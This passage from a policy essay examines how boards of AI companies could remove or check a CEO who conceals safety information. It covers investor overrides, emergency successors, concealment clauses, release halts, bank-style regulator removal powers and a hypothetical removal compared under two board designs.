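The disagreement is mainly over whether investors can tell a justified removal from a reckless one. Suppose mission boards attempt ten removals that investors oppose, of which six are justified and four are reckless. If investors are well informed, they might block three of the reckless removals and only one of the justified ones, and the override does a lot of good. If the evidence is secret, investors can judge by little except the fall in the company's value, which looks the same in both cases.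 They might then block half of each kind, or two reckless removals and three justified ones. In that case, the override is worth having only if a reckless removal does more than one and a half times as much harm as a justified one does good.

Investors will usually be poorly informed in the first week, when the pressure is greatest. A few large shareholders may also be able to reach the required majority by themselves, and some may be suppliers with their own reasons to want the CEO back. One way to limit their power is to weight votes by the square root of each holding. An investor with 16% of the shares would then have four times the votes of an investor with 1%, instead of 16 times. The charter would have to stop large shareholders from splitting their shares among shell companies to get around the rule.

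OpenAI has a milder kind of override. According to Fried and Reiter, holders of two-thirds of the shares that the Foundation doesn't own can remove a third of the commercial directors within 12 months, or two directors on a board of seven. If four directors had voted to dismiss the CEO and investors removed two of them, the CEO's supporters would have a three-to-two majority until the Foundation filled the seats. The Foundation would need replacements ready, but investors could not end its control.

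For removals, the critics have the better argument, because investors are least informed and most opposed when they would vote. But Fried is right that directors should face some check. An untried compromise would let investors end a mission board's future powers after a 90-day wait, but not reinstate the CEO. Directors would have time to show investors their evidence, in confidence if necessary, and could still lose their powers if the evidence was bad.

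### A successor, an investigation and a reason

OpenAI's directors had enough votes to remove the CEO in 2023, but they had no committed successor, no outside investigation and no example they were willing to publish to justify the decision. A board can prepare all three without announcing that it might dismiss anyone.

Many boards don't prepare even for a CEO's sudden death. The *2010 Survey on CEO Succession Planning*, by the search firm Heidrick & Struggles and Stanford's Rock Center, covered 140 CEOs and directors. More than half could not immediately name a permanent successor, and boards spent an average of two hours a year on succession. The survey is old and small, but the Nvidia board's lack of a plan in 2026 suggests the problem persists.

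Interim CEOs are a poor substitute for a permanent successor. *The Use of an Interim CEO during Succession Episodes and Firm Performance* (Ballinger and Marcel, 2010) found that companies that used one performed worse and faced a higher long-term risk of failure, particularly when the interim was someone other than the board's chair. Companies in chaos are more likely to need an interim, which could explain part of the result. *Passing Probation* (Chen, Luo and colleagues, 2015) found that interim CEOs tended to inflate reported earnings, apparently to win the permanent job. An interim CEO at an AI company could similarly rush out a new model to impress the board.

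The finding about chairs suggests giving the emergency role to someone who already has authority over the company and is loyal to the board's decision. Anthropic's chair is the CEO's sister, so the role would have to go to someone else. According to KSL, the lead independent director is Reed Hastings, who ran Netflix for more than 20 years. He could at least steady the business for a few months, though researchers might not follow him.

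Boards should choose the emergency successor themselves, since a CEO will tend to suggest a loyal deputy. They should also ask whether that person would serve after a dismissal as well as after an accident. If the board asks everyone on a short list this every year, the question becomes routine and doesn't reveal whether a dismissal is planned. Someone who agrees may still back out, but it is very useful for the board to know before the vote if a candidate would refuse.

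An outside investigation takes longer and is harder to hide. At both OpenAI and Nvidia, the CEO was back before the investigators had finished. A board could avoid tipping off the CEO by having an outside law firm check every year whether what the CEO told the directors about safety was true. If the directors grew suspicious, they could ask the firm to look harder at something it was already going to review.

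Directors also need a written reason, drafted before the vote, that they could publish the same day. It should rest on documents or on witnesses who have agreed to be named, and leave out trade secrets. A second lawyer could try to refute each sentence as the CEO's lawyer would. The directors should refuse any severance agreement that would stop them from explaining their decision. Farah and Li found that investors reacted worst to dismissals without a clear reason, which gives some support to this approach. However, a cautious lawyer can cut everything persuasive, leaving the board able to say only that it has lost confidence in the CEO.

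### Staff, suppliers and investors after the vote

The remedies in this part address pressure from the people who made OpenAI's board give in. They are untested proposals, and no AI company is publicly known to have adopted them for this purpose.

Employees are the hardest group to address. A private company could start by requiring anyone who agrees to buy employees' shares to complete the purchase even if the CEO changes. Buyers would pay less on those terms, and the discount would show how much of the price depended on the CEO.

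A company could also guarantee part of the value of employees' stock for a year after a forced exit. Suppose 800 employees hold an average of $2 million in stock each and expect a dismissal to cut the price by 40%. The average employee would expect to lose $800,000. If the company guarantees the old price on half of their shares, that loss falls to $400,000, and the guarantee costs the company $320 million. The company would have to set the money aside in advance, because it couldn't pay if it were collapsing.

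A guarantee like this could backfire by giving employees a financial motive to welcome a dismissal if they thought the shares were about to fall for some other reason. The guarantee also would not sway employees who sign a petition out of loyalty.

To prevent job offers like Microsoft's, a major investor or supplier could also promise not to hire more than a handful of the company's staff in the six months after a change of CEO. Individual researchers could still leave, but they couldn't move as a group to a partner that already had the computers they needed. The promise may not be legal, because antitrust law restricts agreements between employers not to hire each other's workers, and California, where most of these companies are based, strongly protects people's freedom to change jobs. It also wouldn't bind rivals that hadn't signed it.

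Supply contracts are more promising, because companies negotiate them in detail anyway. A contract for chips or cloud computing could state that a change of CEO is not a breach and doesn't allow the supplier to delay deliveries or financing. A supplier could still be slow to help with anything the contract left out, and a court case over undelivered chips would take far longer than a boardroom crisis.

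A board can remove a CEO more safely if the company has already collected the money its investors promised. Zinner explains that Google and AMD turned $12.5 billion of the conditional financing they had promised Anthropic into cash by buying shares when it listed. Neither can now withhold that part in a dispute over the CEO. Anthropic did this to raise funds, and there is no sign that it had a dismissal in mind.

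Large investors should hear from the board early, but not so early that they could warn the CEO. Before any dispute arises, directors could agree on one contact at each major investor, who would learn of a dismissal an hour before the public and receive the written reason. At a listed company, these contacts would have to promise to keep the news secret and not to trade on it. The hour would let the board make its case before the CEO calls, though it won't change many minds. The investors could also agree in advance to wait 30 days before offering the dismissed CEO money or a job. Most would probably refuse, since a rival investor could make an offer during those 30 days.

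### Concealment as grounds for dismissal

A Delaware board can usually dismiss a CEO without giving grounds. Contract terms still matter because they determine how much money the CEO leaves with and give directors a standard that everyone accepted before the dispute began.

How a board classifies a dismissal can greatly affect the CEO's severance. In 2019 McDonald's board dismissed the CEO, Steve Easterbrook, over a relationship with an employee, but classified the dismissal as without cause, so he kept his severance. The next year the board found that he had hidden other relationships with staff, and the company sued him. He eventually returned cash and stock worth more than $105 million.

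An AI company could define cause for dismissal to include knowingly giving the board false information about a safety test, an incident or a review. The definition should also cover withholding a serious warning for more than a few days and stopping employees from taking one to the directors. Without that last provision, a CEO could comply by arranging not to hear bad news. The CEO could also sign a quarterly statement listing which tests the company had finished, much as the heads of listed US companies certify their accounts. If the statement was false, the directors could cite it as written evidence and would not have to rely on a disputed forecast.

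Such a clause could lead a CEO to send directors many trivial reports for fear of leaving something out. A more serious weakness is that severance means little to a billionaire. Lichtenberg reports that each of Anthropic's co-founders owns about 240 million ordinary shares, worth roughly $20 billion at the offer price. A clause that took away votes would have more effect. The founders' special share already disappears once the group that holds it has had fewer than three founders for 90 days, so voting power can depend on who stays. The charter could also take away a founder's say in how that share votes if the board dismissed the founder for concealment. Founders would have to agree to this, and they might do so more readily if it applied only to a narrow offense, such as lying about safety tests, than if it applied to every dismissal.

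### Powers short of dismissal

A board can justify delaying a release more easily than dismissing a CEO. Suppose directors estimate a 1% chance of a $50 billion accident if a model is released now, and a 0.4% chance if testing continues for another month. Waiting prevents $300 million of expected harm. If the delay costs $30 million in profit, directors should wait if they give outsiders' losses at least a tenth of the weight they give the company's own. Dismissing the successful CEO in the earlier example required a weight of 0.20 to 0.48.

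OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has the power to halt a release. It is less clear who at Anthropic has the final say. Kevin Frazier, an AI law scholar, told Stokel-Walker that he didn't think he had seen any explicit mandate to defer to the board on such questions. KSL reports that Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee, whose members in October were Vas Narasimhan and Chris Liddell. Both hold seats that the Trust fills, so giving the committee a written right to halt a release would give the Trust's directors an option to try before dismissing the CEO.

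Competition makes it hard for a committee to keep halting releases. Fried and Reiter cite a February 2026 *Wall Street Journal* report that Anthropic, which had a policy of pausing work on models that might be dangerous, said it would no longer do so where a competitor had released a comparable or better model. A committee that halts a release will hear repeatedly that a competitor's model is already out, until it gives way.

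Halts also miss dangers that build up slowly. Goldblatt's *The Inverted Benefit Corporation* argues that OpenAI's controls create real friction but activate "on the wrong triggers", because steady commercial pressure may never trigger a formal checkpoint. If a CEO cuts the safety team's budget by 5% every quarter, there is no single release to halt.

The board could deal with that kind of problem by taking one duty, safety testing, away from the CEO and giving it to an officer whom only the board can dismiss. Similarly, chief risk officers at large US banks must report to a board committee as well as to the CEO. But the CEO would still control hiring, pay and computing power, and could deny the officer all three.

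Suspension is the strongest of these lesser powers, and Market Basket's board used it successfully in 2025. But it gives the CEO weeks to organize a campaign. A short, fixed suspension of, say, 30 days, followed by a published decision, would limit that time and might also reassure investors that the uncertainty will end soon.

### Regulators who can remove executives

Bank regulators in the United States can remove an executive themselves, under section 1818(e) of title 12 of the US Code. They have to show three things:

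- The person broke a law or an order, breached a duty to the bank, or took part in an "unsafe or unsound practice".
- The bank has suffered or will probably suffer damage, its depositors' interests are or could be at risk, or the person gained from the conduct.
- The person was dishonest, or showed "willful or continuing disregard" for the bank's safety or soundness.

The words "will probably" allow regulators to act before the harm occurs. Regulators can suspend an executive immediately if the bank or its depositors need protection. The executive then has ten days to ask a court to lift the suspension. A final order bars the executive from working at almost any insured bank without permission.

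For AI, that ban on working elsewhere could be more valuable than the removal itself. In the earlier example, 80% of the danger moved with the CEO to a new employer. If an industry-wide ban cut that share to 10%, the weight a board must give outsiders' losses before it would dismiss the CEO would fall from 1.02 to 0.23.

US regulators typically issue dozens of these orders a year, and issued more after the 2008 financial crisis. Most are against bank staff who stole or lied, and few are against the heads of large banks. John Stumpf, the former CEO of Wells Fargo, accepted a lifetime ban in 2020 over the bank's fake-account scandal, more than three years after he left.

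Britain's Senior Managers Regime, which began in 2016, works mainly by requiring regulators to approve people as fit for a bank's top posts before they start. Each manager has a written list of responsibilities, and regulators can penalize a manager who didn't take reasonable steps to prevent a breach in an area on that list. They can also withdraw approval or ban someone from the industry.

Public penalties under this regime have been rare, but it can work without a formal removal, as it did with Jes Staley, the head of Barclays. In 2018 regulators fined him about £640,000 for trying to identify a whistleblower, and he kept his job. In 2021 they told Barclays their preliminary conclusions about how he had described his relationship with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, and he left within days. They formally banned him two years later, and a tribunal upheld the ban in 2025. The regulators'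 findings gave the board a reason that outsiders could accept, and a mission board would need this from regulators more than anything else.

No regulator has an equivalent power over the heads of AI companies. The attorneys general of California and Delaware can intervene if the OpenAI Foundation neglects its mission, but Fried and Reiter doubt that they would have the will, means or political clout to do so. Creating a similar power for AI would require a new law, a list of posts that need approval, and inspectors who can read a company's test results. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic is willing to host embedded evaluators without waiting for its rivals. These evaluators could do some of an inspector's work, but they couldn't remove anyone. A ban would also need international cooperation, since a barred CEO could otherwise start again abroad.

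A government might use the power to dismiss AI executives for its own purposes. In February 2026 Anthropic resisted demands from the US Department of Defense that OpenAI did not visibly resist. Goldblatt attributes the difference to the conviction of Anthropic's leader, because OpenAI had the more elaborate mission controls. If the department had been able to dismiss AI executives, it might have dismissed that leader. The bank rules offer some protection against this because they require proof of specific misconduct and allow an appeal to a court. An AI law would need grounds for removal at least as narrow. It would also need a regulator whose leaders the president couldn't easily replace, and Congress may be unable to guarantee that.

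### One imagined removal under two designs

Suppose a private AI company has seven directors, fast-growing revenue and a popular founder as CEO. The CEO tells the board that outside testers have cleared a new model. A safety engineer knows that the company cut off the testers' access halfway through the testing.

Under the weak design, the engineer can report only to a manager who works for the CEO. One director hears the story from a friend weeks later, and she and two colleagues quietly collect screenshots. Under the strong design, the engineer calls an investigator who works for the directors and has the right to read the test logs. The investigator compares the logs with the statement the CEO signed that quarter and finds the statement is false.

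The weak board has no power to stop the release, so it can only dismiss the CEO or do nothing. Most of its members joined at the CEO's invitation. On a Friday, the board votes four to three for dismissal, though one of the four is unsure. The strong board first halts the release, then suspends the CEO for 30 days while outside lawyers conduct interviews. During the suspension, the CEO calls investors and senior researchers. The directors, most of them chosen by an independent trust, then read the lawyers' report and vote five to two for dismissal.

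The weak board announces only that it has lost confidence in the CEO, and its interim leader, who heard the news the night before, wants the CEO back. The strong board publishes two pages that quote the false statement and describe the logs. Its emergency successor, who agreed a year earlier to serve after any dismissal, speaks to the staff within the hour.

By Monday, a buyer has canceled the weak company's employee share sale, and its main supplier has offered jobs to all its employees. Investors threaten to use their override, the fourth director changes sides, and the board reinstates the CEO on Wednesday. At the strong company, the share sale goes ahead at a lower price, and the supplier's contract bars it from hiring employees en masse or delaying chips. Investors have to wait 90 days to use their override. Some of the best researchers still leave with the CEO to start a rival, and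 no regulator can stop them. The company finishes the tests and releases the model two months late.

The strong design could fail at any of these points. The table gives illustrative odds for each step, assuming the earlier steps succeeded.

| Step | Weak design | Strong design |
|---|---|---|
| The warning reaches the directors | 40% | 80% |
| They can prove it | 30% | 60% |
| A majority votes for dismissal | 30% | 60% |
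| The CEO stays out for a year | 20% | 60% |
| All four | 0.7% | 17% |

With these numbers, a lasting removal is about 24 times as likely under the strong design as under the weak one, but the strong design still fails five times out of six. Fixing only the last step of the weak design, by protecting staff and securing supplies, would raise its chance of success from 0.7% to about 2%.
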